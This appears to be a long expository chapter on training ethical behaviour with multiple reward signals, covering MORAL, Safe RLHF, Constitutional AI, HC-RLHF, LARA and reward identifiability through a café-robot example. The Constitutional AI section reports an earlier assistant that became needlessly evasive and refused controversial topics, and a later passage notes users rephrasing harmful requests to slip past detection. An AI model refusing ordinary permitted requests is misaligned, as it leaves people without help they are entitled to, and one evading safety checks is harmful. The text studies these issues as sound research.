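In the café, any weight above 4 gives the same behaviour as putting ethics first. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a weight exists in general, under certain conditions. Their agent has an individual reward $R_0$ for its task and an ethical reward in two parts. $R_N$ is a penalty for violating norms, and $R_E$ is a bonus for praiseworthy actions. They call a policy *ethical* if it does as well as possible on both parts. An *ethical-optimal* policy earns the most task reward of all the ethical ones. The theorem guarantees a weight $w_e$ such that every policy that maximizes

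$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

is ethical-optimal.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and so finitely many policies that always take the same action in a given state. Each unethical policy falls short of the ethical ones by some definite amount. A large enough weight makes that shortfall outweigh whatever the policy gains on the task, and the largest weight needed for any of these policies works for all of them. The theorem also requires at least one ethical policy, and there is none if every available policy breaks a norm or misses some praise that another would earn.

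To find the smallest sufficient weight, the designer proceeds in three steps:

1. She computes the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are best for at least one weight.
2. She picks out the two with the highest ethical value.
3. She finds the weight at which these two tie. Any higher weight favours the more ethical one.

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simulated agent that finds garbage blocking its way to work. The agent can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. It receives 20 points when it reaches its destination and loses 1 point for each earlier step. It also gains 1 ethical point for using the bin and loses 1 for hitting the other agent. In the table below, a higher ethical value is better.

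| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | Below 5.2 |
| Never throw it at the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The bottom policy scores 0.84 points lower on task value than the middle policy and 0.12 points higher on ethical value, so the agent will prefer it only if the weight on ethical value exceeds 0.84/0.12 = 7.

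The threshold of 7 depends on the scale of the rewards. The earlier paper used the same game with ethical rewards ten times as large, and the threshold was 0.7. The 2022 paper mixes the two scales. It derives a threshold of 7, then reports a successful training run with a weight of 0.71. With the rewards in that paper, a weight of 0.71 still favours throwing the garbage aside. The ethical value the agent reached, 2.4, suggests that the run used the older rewards. A designer who mixed the scales this way when training a real robot would get the opposite of what the theorem guarantees.

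Vamplew and colleagues maintain that one number can't represent a lexicographic ordering. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only finite problems. Suppose the robot could ask with any degree of insistence, and that asking with an ethical penalty of $c$ had an effectiveness of $4 + \sqrt{c}$. For any weight $w$ on ethics, the best choice would be $c = 1/(4w^2)$. With a weight of 10, this is 0.0025. A larger weight shrinks it but never to zero, whereas a robot that puts ethics first would choose exactly zero.

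A high weight also magnifies mistakes in the ethical function. If $w$ is 100 and the robot's estimate of the penalty for cutting in is 0.1 too low, the error amounts to 10 points, more than any action earns in the café. The researchers avoid this problem by writing the norms and bonuses themselves, but a function learned from human feedback would contain such errors. The guarantee also applies only to an agent that has found the best policy, so the agent may break norms while it is still learning.

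The definition of an ethical policy is also demanding. In the garbage game, an agent that never hits anyone still doesn't qualify if it doesn't use the bin. In the café, the method would make the robot wait every time, even though the customers consider asking acceptable. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem too restrictive, but say the guarantee requires it. They also say that constrained problems can't express an ordering of objectives. This is true if the designer sets the limit without regard to what is achievable, but if the limit is the lowest achievable ethical cost, the constrained robot also puts ethics first.

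Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, later tried the method on a conversational agent that surveys people while they play a game. The agent learned with a simulated user to gather as much information as possible while treating the user with respect.

### Who sets the weight?

The theorem helps a designer who has already decided that ethics should win every conflict. If she wants a different balance, someone has to choose it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that this choice shouldn't be left to the engineers, who are rarely ethicists or lawyers and may not bear responsibility for what the system does. But few people could say, in numbers, how much effectiveness the agent should give up to avoid a given amount of rudeness.

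Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, infer the weights from people's choices instead. Their agent learns in two stages:

1. Experts demonstrate social norms. From each expert's demonstrations, the agent learns a separate reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, and the designer can add a reward for the task.
2. The agent trains on a weighted sum of these rewards. From time to time, it shows one expert two stretches of its own behaviour, asks which is better, and uses the answer to update its estimate of the weights.

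The update uses the Bradley-Terry model, but with the reward functions held fixed and only the weights unknown. Suppose the café robot thinks $w$ is equally likely to be 1 or 5 and shows the customer a trip on which it cuts in and one on which it waits. If her weight is 1, the trips are worth 7 and 4, and she would choose waiting with a probability of about 5%. If it is 5, they are worth −1 and 4, and she would choose waiting more than 99% of the time. When she chooses waiting, the probability that her weight is 5 rises from 50% to about 95%, and the robot starts to wait. A comparison between asking and waiting would have raised that probability only to about 77%. MORAL selects pairs whose answer it can't predict, which here also leads it to compare cutting in with waiting.

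This combines both sides of the earlier dispute. The agent keeps several reward functions, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend, and treats the weights as hidden quantities it must learn, much as Abel and colleagues treat the whole utility function.

Peschl and colleagues first tested MORAL in a small simulated building with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The task reward counted only time spent at the extinguisher, and the agent learned from 50 demonstrations to value rescuing people. A simulated expert then compared pairs of runs, preferring the one that saved more people and breaking ties by time at the extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved an average of 5.76 people and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. So a weighted sum of the two rewards came close to what an expert who always put ethics first wanted.

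For comparison, the researchers trained a single reward model on 1,000 answers, using the method from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. That agent saved almost as many people, 5.62, but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. The researchers suggest that the single model lost what it had learned about the fire as it learned to save people. MORAL had an advantage in this test because it also had the demonstrations and the task reward. The test shows that separate functions can greatly reduce the number of answers needed when someone has already supplied that information, but it leaves open how the two methods would compare if both had it.

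In a larger test, the agent could deliver packages, help people or clean up, and had to avoid breaking vases. One set of demonstrations showed only helping and the other only cleaning, but both avoided the vases. MORAL closely matched most of the ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning that the simulated expert asked for. The expert's feedback didn't cover vases, and the agent broke more of them when deliveries had more weight, because the delivery reward ignored them. The researchers then left out the delivery reward and had the expert always prefer the run that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on. Both reward functions learned from the demonstrations penalized breaking vases, and MORAL doesn't allow negative weights, so no preference the expert gave could make the agent value breaking them. The person who sets the trade-off can therefore choose among the demonstrators'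 norms but can't reverse one they all share, provided the agent learned it correctly.

Real people's answers would be noisier. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the agent matched the requested ratios much less closely. When Yu and colleagues' workers had two options, they contradicted themselves about as often as if 27% of their ratings were coin flips and the rest never changed. Even with 30% random answers, MORAL did slightly better by choosing its questions than it did with randomly chosen questions and perfect answers.

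The demonstrations were also cleaner than real ones. Programs produced them, and the rescuers did nothing but rescue, so the learned reward contained nothing about the firefighting task. Real demonstrations would mix ethics with the task. Someone who compares two trips also gives an overall verdict, which is a different judgment from whether a trip was effective or whether it was acceptable. A robot that learns this way needs three kinds of human input, one for the task, one for ethics and one for how to weigh them against each other. MORAL takes the last from a single expert. If that expert is the customer waiting for her drink, she benefits from a low weight on ethics, and the people in the queue are worse off.

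## What happens when language models are trained on separate signals?

Researchers have also trained language models, programs that write text piece by piece, on separate human judgments. Here the user's request is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the model is the policy. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a single reward model on preference comparisons.

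When annotators pick the better of two replies, that one choice has to reflect everything that makes a reply good. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one reply answers in full while the other refuses and warns of the legal risks. The first follows the instruction better and the second is safer, so an annotator who can name only one winner has to decide which quality matters more. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Safe RLHF* to argue for asking about each quality separately.

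### Two judgments of each reply

In Safe RLHF, an annotator first checks each reply against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations and animal abuse. She labels it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. She then compares two replies to the same request, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the example, the full answer wins on helpfulness, loses on harmlessness and gets the label "unsafe". The labels don't depend on the comparison, so the two replies in a pair can both be safe or both be unsafe.

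In early consultations, Dai and colleagues learned that annotators might struggle with this separation into "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates against an answer key and kept the 70 whose answers matched at least 90% of it.

With this preparation, annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments. When they gave only one overall preference, agreement was 61.65%. The researchers also checked a sample of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

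Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so annotators still disagreed often even when asked separate questions. Agreement also doesn't show that they judged the standards separately. If they all marked dangerous replies as unhelpful, they would agree with each other while mixing the two standards.

### A cost model with a zero

The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model $R$ with the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

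$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the more helpful reply, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The harmlessness data train a cost model $C$, for which $y_w$ is the more *harmful* reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

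The label $s$ is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term has the same form as the reward loss, and alone it would not give the cost model a natural zero. The second term does so by penalizing positive costs for safe replies and negative costs for unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues derive it by imagining a reply on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. An unsafe reply should be judged more harmful than this imagined reply, and a safe one less harmful.

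Suppose the cost model gives the full answer a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of 1. The order is right, so the comparison term is small, at 0.31. The full answer is labeled unsafe, and its positive cost adds 0.13. The refusal is labeled safe, so its positive cost adds 1.31, for a total loss of 1.75. If the model lowers both costs by 1.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, the comparison term stays at 0.31 but the total falls to 1.26, because the sign of each cost now matches its label.

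The resulting function is an ethical cost that also serves as a permissibility function, because its sign shows whether annotators would accept a reply and its size shows how harmful they would find it. On test data, the cost models from three rounds of training correctly identified the more harmful of two replies 74% to 76% of the time. They predicted the safe-or-unsafe label correctly 95.62% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the other two. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost instead, training improved harmlessness much less, so the comparisons were useful in addition to the labels.

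### Training under a limit

Ideally, no reply would have a cost above 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible reply, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le -d$$

They set $d$ to 0 in the first round and to 3 in the other two, which left a margin below the boundary. A Lagrangian multiplier enforces this limit by adjusting the weight given to cost during training. A further penalty keeps the language model close to its version at the start of the round.

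Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers assemble a set of requests. From the second round on, they also attack the current model and add requests that still draw harmful replies from it.
2. The model writes three to six different replies to each request, and annotators label and compare them.
3. The researchers train a reward model and a cost model on the judgments.
4. They train the language model to maximize reward under the limit.

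The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model that follows instructions. After three rounds of training, annotators judged 2.45% of its replies to the test requests harmful, down from 53.08%. A model could score 0% by refusing every request, but human evaluators also found the new model more helpful. Its Elo rating, which summarizes wins and losses in paired comparisons, rose by about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Much of the test set consisted of requests designed around harm, so these gains are weaker evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests.

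To test how much the separation mattered, the researchers also trained a model on annotators' single overall preferences about the first round's replies. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The annotators reported their actual overall preferences, so this comparison is fairer than the one in Multiagent Tetris, where the blended signal could contradict itself. Safe RLHF still had more information to learn from, because its annotators answered several questions about the same replies.

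Dai and colleagues also kept both models but replaced the limit with a fixed weight on cost. Weights of 0.01, 0.5, 5, 10 and 100 improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

In theory, a limit and a fixed weight lead to the same best policy if the weight is set to the right value. This result may have occurred because none of the seven weights was close enough to that value, or because changing the weight during training helps the model learn. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it is stronger evidence for adjusting the weight automatically than for a limit being better in principle.

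### Separate labels, one preference model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, built at the AI company Anthropic, in which developers collected two kinds of judgments but trained only one function. People supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and a language model supplied 182,831 for harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, the researchers showed the model a conversation, two replies and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to the two replies as the training label.

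Bai and colleagues then mixed both sets of comparisons and trained a single preference model on them. That model gives each reply one score, so nobody can tell from a low score whether the reply was useless or harmful. To make harmlessness count for more, a developer would have to change the mixture of data and retrain the preference model. With Safe RLHF's two models, she could change the limit and retrain only the language model.

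In Safe RLHF, the ethical signal comes from people judging individual replies, while in Constitutional AI people write general principles and a model applies them. Written principles make the standard easier to read and revise. But if the model applies a principle badly, the error enters thousands of labels, even though no person made that judgment.

Bai and colleagues adopted this approach partly because an earlier assistant had become evasive. Crowdworkers comparing replies for harmfulness had favored stock phrases such as "I can't answer that," so the assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of a conversation. The researchers report that the new assistant was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. Crowdworkers also rated it as less harmful than the assistant trained on human harmlessness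 labels, but they had been told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless, which put the older assistant at a disadvantage. With too much training, the new assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to its replies.

A separate cost model doesn't prevent needless refusals by itself. If a user asks how to kill a weed and the assistant refuses, the refusal poses no risk in any of the 14 categories, so the cost model scores it as low-cost. Only the reward model can penalize it. Separate scores at least let a designer see that the refusal did well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness. The evidence on evasiveness comes from assistants trained in 2022, and later models may refuse more or less often.

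### Several objectives, equal weights

Keeping the reward functions separate does not protect an objective if training then adds them up. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model for helpfulness, honesty (admitting uncertainty and limitations) and truthfulness (getting the facts right). Each value had its own comparisons and reward model.

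In one test, the researchers combined the three rewards with equal weights and maximized the combined reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Safe RLHF also uses. Their own method gives the language model three output layers, called heads, on top of a shared network. Each head learns from the comparisons for one value, and the model averages the heads when it writes a reply. Reward models produced all the scores below, and higher is better.

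| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| PPO on the combined reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| Three heads, averaged | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

PPO made the model more helpful but less honest and truthful than it was before training. A limit on how far honesty and truthfulness could fall would have prevented this trade-off.

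Equal weights can't be the whole explanation, because the three-headed model also averages its heads equally. The three-headed model's scores add up to 1.26, compared with 1.11 for PPO and 1.07 for the starting model, so PPO missed a better solution if the scores are simply added with equal weight. PPO may have been maximizing a somewhat different total, however. Shen and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale before combining them, which could have given gains in helpfulness more influence than the table suggests.

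The two heads were very similar. On its own, the helpfulness head scored 0.631 for helpfulness and 0.347 for honesty, while the honesty head scored 0.626 and 0.352. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Helpfulness and honesty usually went together in this data, with a correlation of 0.715, so there was little in it to make the heads differ.

Shen and colleagues therefore also built a set of 7,500 comparisons in which the more helpful reply was always the less honest one. A model with a single head had to learn from contradictory preferences, and its honesty score fell to 0.073. Separate heads kept both scores above those of the starting model. Each head scored highest on its own value, but the helpfulness head led by only 0.620 to 0.605 and the honesty head by 0.360 to 0.350, so the two did not learn sharply different sets of values.

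### What a limit on the average permits

In the café, a limit on average ethical cost let the robot cut in on a third of its errands. Safe RLHF's limit has the same weakness, and negative costs make it worse. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers two requests, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second reply is unsafe. Extreme caution with one user offsets harm to another, an effect the researchers call "safety compensation".

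They tested this on a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the same kind of limit did not make it safer. Peng and colleagues then replaced each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that safe replies count as 0 and can't offset unsafe ones. In the example, the average becomes 2.5, and the penalty continues until the second reply is safe. With this change, fewer replies were unsafe. The method still relies on the cost model to recognize unsafe ones.

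The average is also only an estimate, because developers can check a finite number of replies. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this problem with a method called HC-RLHF. It divides the requests into two sets and works as follows:

1. Using the first set, it trains the language model to maximize reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
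2. The finished model answers the second set, which training has not touched, and the cost model scores the replies.
3. The method calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:
$$U = \bar C + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$
4. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the model she had before.

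Here $\bar C$ is the average cost of the $m$ test replies, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The setting $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of approving a model that breaks the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the test replies have an average cost of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 3. With 400 replies, the upper bound is about −0.06 and the model passes, but with 100 it is about 0.14 and the model fails. Safe RLHF would treat both cases alike because it uses only the estimated average.

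Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a small language model and $\delta$ set to 0.1, and no trial returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. Every model they trained passed the final test, so the trials show that the pessimistic training worked, but they don't show how well the test catches a bad model. In a second experiment, they tried five limits, from 0 down to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

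HC-RLHF can establish with 90% confidence that the average cost of a model's replies is below 0. Because this is an average, a very safe reply can still offset an unsafe one. The guarantee holds only if users' requests after release resemble those in the test, and people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. It also depends on the cost model, which the researchers trained on comparisons alone, without the term for safe and unsafe labels. HC-RLHF therefore can't establish that a cost of 0 separates safe replies from unsafe ones.

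### Setting the trade-off when the model answers

All of these methods fix the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training, so a new limit requires more training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and apply the balance when it answers. Their method, LARA, needs a reward model, a cost model and a small set of sample requests:

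1. The language model writes several replies to each sample request.
2. For a trial price $\lambda$, LARA multiplies each reply's original probability by $\exp\big((R - \lambda C)/\beta\big)$, rescales the results to add up to 1, and calculates the average cost. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the new probabilities follow the original ones.
3. It adjusts $\lambda$ until the average cost meets the limit. A higher price never raises the average cost, so a simple search finds the right one.
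4. When a user sends a request, the language model writes several replies and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$.

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write a harmful answer, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, or a refusal, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Let $\beta$ be 1 and the limit 0. At a price of 0, the harmful answer has a probability of 88% and the average cost is 1.64. At a price of about 0.9, the harmful answer's probability falls to a third and the average cost is 0. Step 4 only approximates this result. If the model writes two replies at the higher price, it returns a harmful one only when both are harmful, which happens a quarter of the time rather than a third.

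Keeping the two functions separate lets a developer change the limit and search for a new penalty weight without retraining anything. But the language model has to write several replies for every one it returns, and the weight may be wrong if real requests differ from the sample requests.

On 1,024 test requests, choosing among whole replies with LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which does change the model, did better still. These results were scored with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate both qualities instead, changing the penalty for harm hardly affected the ratings. Across all the methods and penalties tested, its two scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models. GPT-4o-mini's scores apparently both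 reflected a single overall assessment of each reply.

The researchers conclude that the specialized models are better for judging the trade-off. Those models learned from annotators who were told to judge the two qualities separately, so their low correlation is unsurprising and doesn't prove that they separate the qualities correctly. The finding also casts some doubt on earlier results. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge when they compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights, and part of the evidence that HC-RLHF improves on Safe RLHF also came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 blends the two qualities in the same way, a model that wins on both may only be writing replies that make a better overall impression.

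### Harmful replies and wrong conduct

Harmlessness is only one part of ethics. Most of Safe RLHF's 14 categories concern what a reply contains or what it might help someone do. One covers unethical behaviour without violence, such as lying and cheating, but none covers breaking a promise to a user or favouring one customer over another. The honesty labels in Shen and colleagues' experiment address some of what these categories leave out, and show that developers can collect signals for other values in the same way.

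The annotators also work offline, judging finished replies between rounds of training, so they don't see the model respond to their feedback as they give it. They usually aren't the people a bad reply would affect, either. Repeated rounds restore some interaction, because annotators see replies from the latest model and can object to faults that earlier training introduced.

Safe RLHF is also limited to a single request and reply. The cost model scores each reply once, at its end, and later conversations don't add to that score. Suppose the café replaces its robot with a chatbot that takes orders, and two customers ask for the last bottle of lemonade in separate conversations. The chatbot says yes to both. An annotator who sees either reply alone would find it helpful and label it safe, so training with the reward and cost models would not teach the chatbot to refuse the second customer.

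## Can the feedback distinguish an ethical value from the task?

Safe RLHF trained its cost model on labels that concerned harm alone. A customer who gives the café robot one overall verdict supplies no such labels, so the robot would have to work out how much of the verdict was about ethics. Suppose she judges each trip by its effectiveness minus three times its ethical cost. Cutting in then scores 9 − 6 = 3, asking to go first scores 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, and waiting scores 4. Another customer might care nothing for ethics and think the three actions have an effectiveness of 3, 4.5 and 4. Both customers would give the same verdicts, so the robot could not tell them apart however many verdicts they gave on this errand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a reward function *partially identifiable* when another one would produce exactly the same feedback.

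The two explanations recommend different actions when the task changes but the norm does not. Suppose the robot now has to fetch napkins, and its designer supplies new effectiveness scores of 8 for cutting in, 5 for asking and 4 for waiting. If ethics played no part in the old verdicts, the robot has nothing to subtract and should cut in. If the customer was subtracting three times the ethical cost, the totals are 2, 3.5 and 4, and the robot should wait.

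A robot that already knew the task reward for fetching drinks could have separated the parts earlier by subtracting 9, 6 and 4 from the verdicts and attributing the differences of −6, −1.5 and 0 to ethics. However, any mistake in the task reward would end up in the ethical part. If cutting in was really worth only 7 because some of the drink spills, the verdict would be 1, and the robot would record 8 points of ethical objection instead of 6.

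### One norm, several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, apply this subtraction to behaviour. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If the robot knows the reward for each task, it can look for profitable actions that an expert could have taken but didn't, and infer that a constraint forbids them. With one task, the method works as follows:

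1. The agent learns the policy that earns the most task reward under its current guess at the constraint.
2. It compares this policy with the expert's demonstrations and picks a new constraint that penalizes its own behaviour as much as possible relative to the expert's.
3. It repeats both steps and keeps the constraint that does best on validation data.

An expert's demonstrations leave out many harmless actions as well as the forbidden ones. If she always asks to go first when she fetches a drink, the robot may conclude that waiting is forbidden. Kim and colleagues therefore train one policy for each task and choose a single constraint from the pooled data. Demonstrations of a less urgent errand, on which the expert waits, would show that waiting is allowed.

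Kim and colleagues also prove when such data identify the constraint exactly, apart from its scale. There must be as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and none may be a mixture of the others. In every task, the expert must also have been able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint. A café with 100 states and three actions would need 300 such policies. Kim and colleagues consider this requirement too strong for realistic problems, so they aim instead for policies that match the expert's safety and task performance. In their simulations, they recovered the true constraint on certain tasks when they limited the learner in advance to constraints of roughly the right form.

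The idea of a constraint shared across tasks goes back at least to *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), whose example is a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident whatever its destination. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) removes the need to know the task rewards. According to Kim and colleagues, it does so by treating any unseen behaviour as unsafe, which can leave the agent far from the best policy on a new task.

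### Different costs, same behaviour

Even a signal about ethics alone can leave the ethical function uncertain. In the lemonade example, making the second promise has a cost of 0 and breaking it has a cost of 1 a step later, so the evening's discounted cost is 0.9. Potential-based shaping can move this cost without changing the best policy. If the state with two outstanding promises has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, the cost of making the second promise becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the cost of breaking it becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0.

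The total is still 0.9, so people who compare whole evenings would give the same answers under either function. But the new function puts all the blame on making the promise and none on breaking it. Anyone who read its values as moral judgments would conclude that breaking a promise is harmless. The difference could also affect behaviour if a shop opened next door. The training data doesn't specify a penalty for buying a second bottle. If the robot assumes 0, it will expect a total penalty of 0.9 from promising and buying, and will keep refusing one of the customers for a penalty of 0.1.

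*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of this ambiguity remains with unlimited data. Comparisons of complete runs cannot rule out the shaping described above, but comparisons of arbitrary fragments can, because a viewer may see a clip that starts after the promises and judge the breach by itself. In theory, fragment comparisons identify the reward of every possible step if people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and people can compare a single step with an empty clip, which sets the zero point of the reward scale.

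Demonstrations can also fail to show which outcomes carry an ethical cost. Suppose cutting in bumps somebody half the time and has an average cost of 2. The cost could be 2 every time, or 4 with a bump and 0 without. A demonstrator who weighs only average costs would behave the same way in both cases. If the café becomes so crowded that every attempt causes a bump, the true cost is either 2 or 4, and her demonstrations don't help the robot decide which. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a new environment changes the outcomes of actions, data of this kind may leave the reward there completely unconstrained. The proof requires rewards that depend on what happens after an action. In the café example, separate labels for trips with and without a bump would show which cost is correct.

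Differences between the functions that fit the data don't matter if they all lead to the same policy and the robot never leaves its training environment, but they do matter if the ethical function is supposed to carry over to other tasks. Even if fragments identified the customer's overall score for every step, they would not show how much of that score came from effectiveness and how much from ethics.

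### Recovering several values from comparisons

Separating an ethical value from the task is easier if people also answer a question about each value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), simulated people compare two stretches of behaviour once for each value and once overall. From these comparisons, the SVSL-P algorithm infers one reward function per value, which everyone shares. It also sorts people into groups, infers how much weight each group gives each value, and learns a policy for each group. While learning, it asks for comparisons of new behaviour from those policies.

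One test world is a building fire, where the values are professionalism and proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the other, a car tries to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy roads (comfort). Achievement is close to a task, and safety is close to an ethical value. The researchers measured recovery of the values as the share of held-out comparisons that the learned functions predicted correctly. They compared SVSL-P with PbMORL, an earlier method that learns several rewards from comparisons but doesn't look for groups.

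| World | Comparison | SVSL-P | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Overall | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Fire | Professionalism | 96.7% | 86.3% |
| Fire | Proximity | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Car | Overall | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Car | Achievement | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Car | Safety | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Car | Comfort | 74.8% | 64.9% |

In the car world, PbMORL predicted 89% of overall preferences but only 75% of safety judgments. A designer who checked only the overall figure would have missed the lower accuracy on safety. SVSL-P did better on safety, though comfort showed the same gap. SVSL-P's results also varied between runs, and it sometimes learned two different sets of weights that led to the same policy, so watching the agent would not reveal which set it had learned.

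*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses several teachers with different objectives. Each teacher compares pairs of short segments of the agent's behavior, and the agent learns a separate reward model from each teacher's answers. It then trains a set of policies that balance the models in different ways. In most of the experiments, the teachers are programs. None of the objectives is an ethical value. For example, one teacher might reward a simulated running robot for speed while the other rewards it for saving energy.

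A LEMUR teacher can care about several things at once, so its feedback can have the same problem as an overall verdict. Adikari and colleagues point out that an answer constrains only one weighted combination of the components, so they vary the weights slightly from one question to the next. In the café, the difference between the scores for cutting in and waiting is 5 − 2$w$. It is 3 at a weight of 1 and −1 at a weight of 3, and these two results are enough to recover the 5 points of effectiveness and the ethical penalty of 2. A program can easily answer under altered weights, but a customer would have to say which trip she would prefer if manners mattered a third as much to her as they do.

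The researchers measured how well each learned model recovered its teacher's true scores. They used a rank correlation for individual states and an alignment coefficient for whole trajectories. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement.

| Simulated task | States | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.945 | 0.856 |
| Running robot | 0.710 | 0.898 |
| Robot arm closing a drawer | 0.520 | 0.347 |

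These figures concern each teacher's combined score, so they don't show whether LEMUR found the right components inside it. The policies apparently didn't depend on finding them, since the agent still learned effective compromises when the researchers replaced the models with ordinary ones that don't separate components. The agent also learned a balanced gait in a small test where the researchers acted as the two teachers, with 200 comparisons each.

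If one teacher judged only the task and the other only the agent's conduct, LEMUR would learn a task model and an ethical model. The designer would have separated the two by choosing what to ask each teacher, so the agent would not have had to discover the distinction.

### Correct labels, wrong lesson

Even when people answer separate questions about the task and the ethics, the behaviour they judge may not separate the two. Suppose that during training, somebody jostles the robot and spills the drink whenever it jumps the queue, but nothing spills when it asks or waits. The customer objects only to the queue-jumping and labels every trip correctly on the ethical channel. The ethical model can still fit all her labels by detecting spills instead of queue-jumping.

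| Trip | Seen in training? | Customer's label | Spill detector's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in, spills | Yes | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Asks, no spill | Yes | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Cuts in, no spill | No | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Waits, spills | No | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

This can happen even when teachers keep their two signals separate. Spilling is a way of doing the errand badly, so the robot would have learned a task standard from an ethical channel with no task feedback mixed in. More trips of the same kind would only make the model more confident in that standard.

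Live feedback can correct only half of the error. A robot that treats only spills as wrong may learn to cut in without spilling, and the customer will then object. But if it also avoids waiting whenever it might spill, she has nothing to correct. Somebody has to show the model both missing cases, cutting in without spilling and spilling while waiting.

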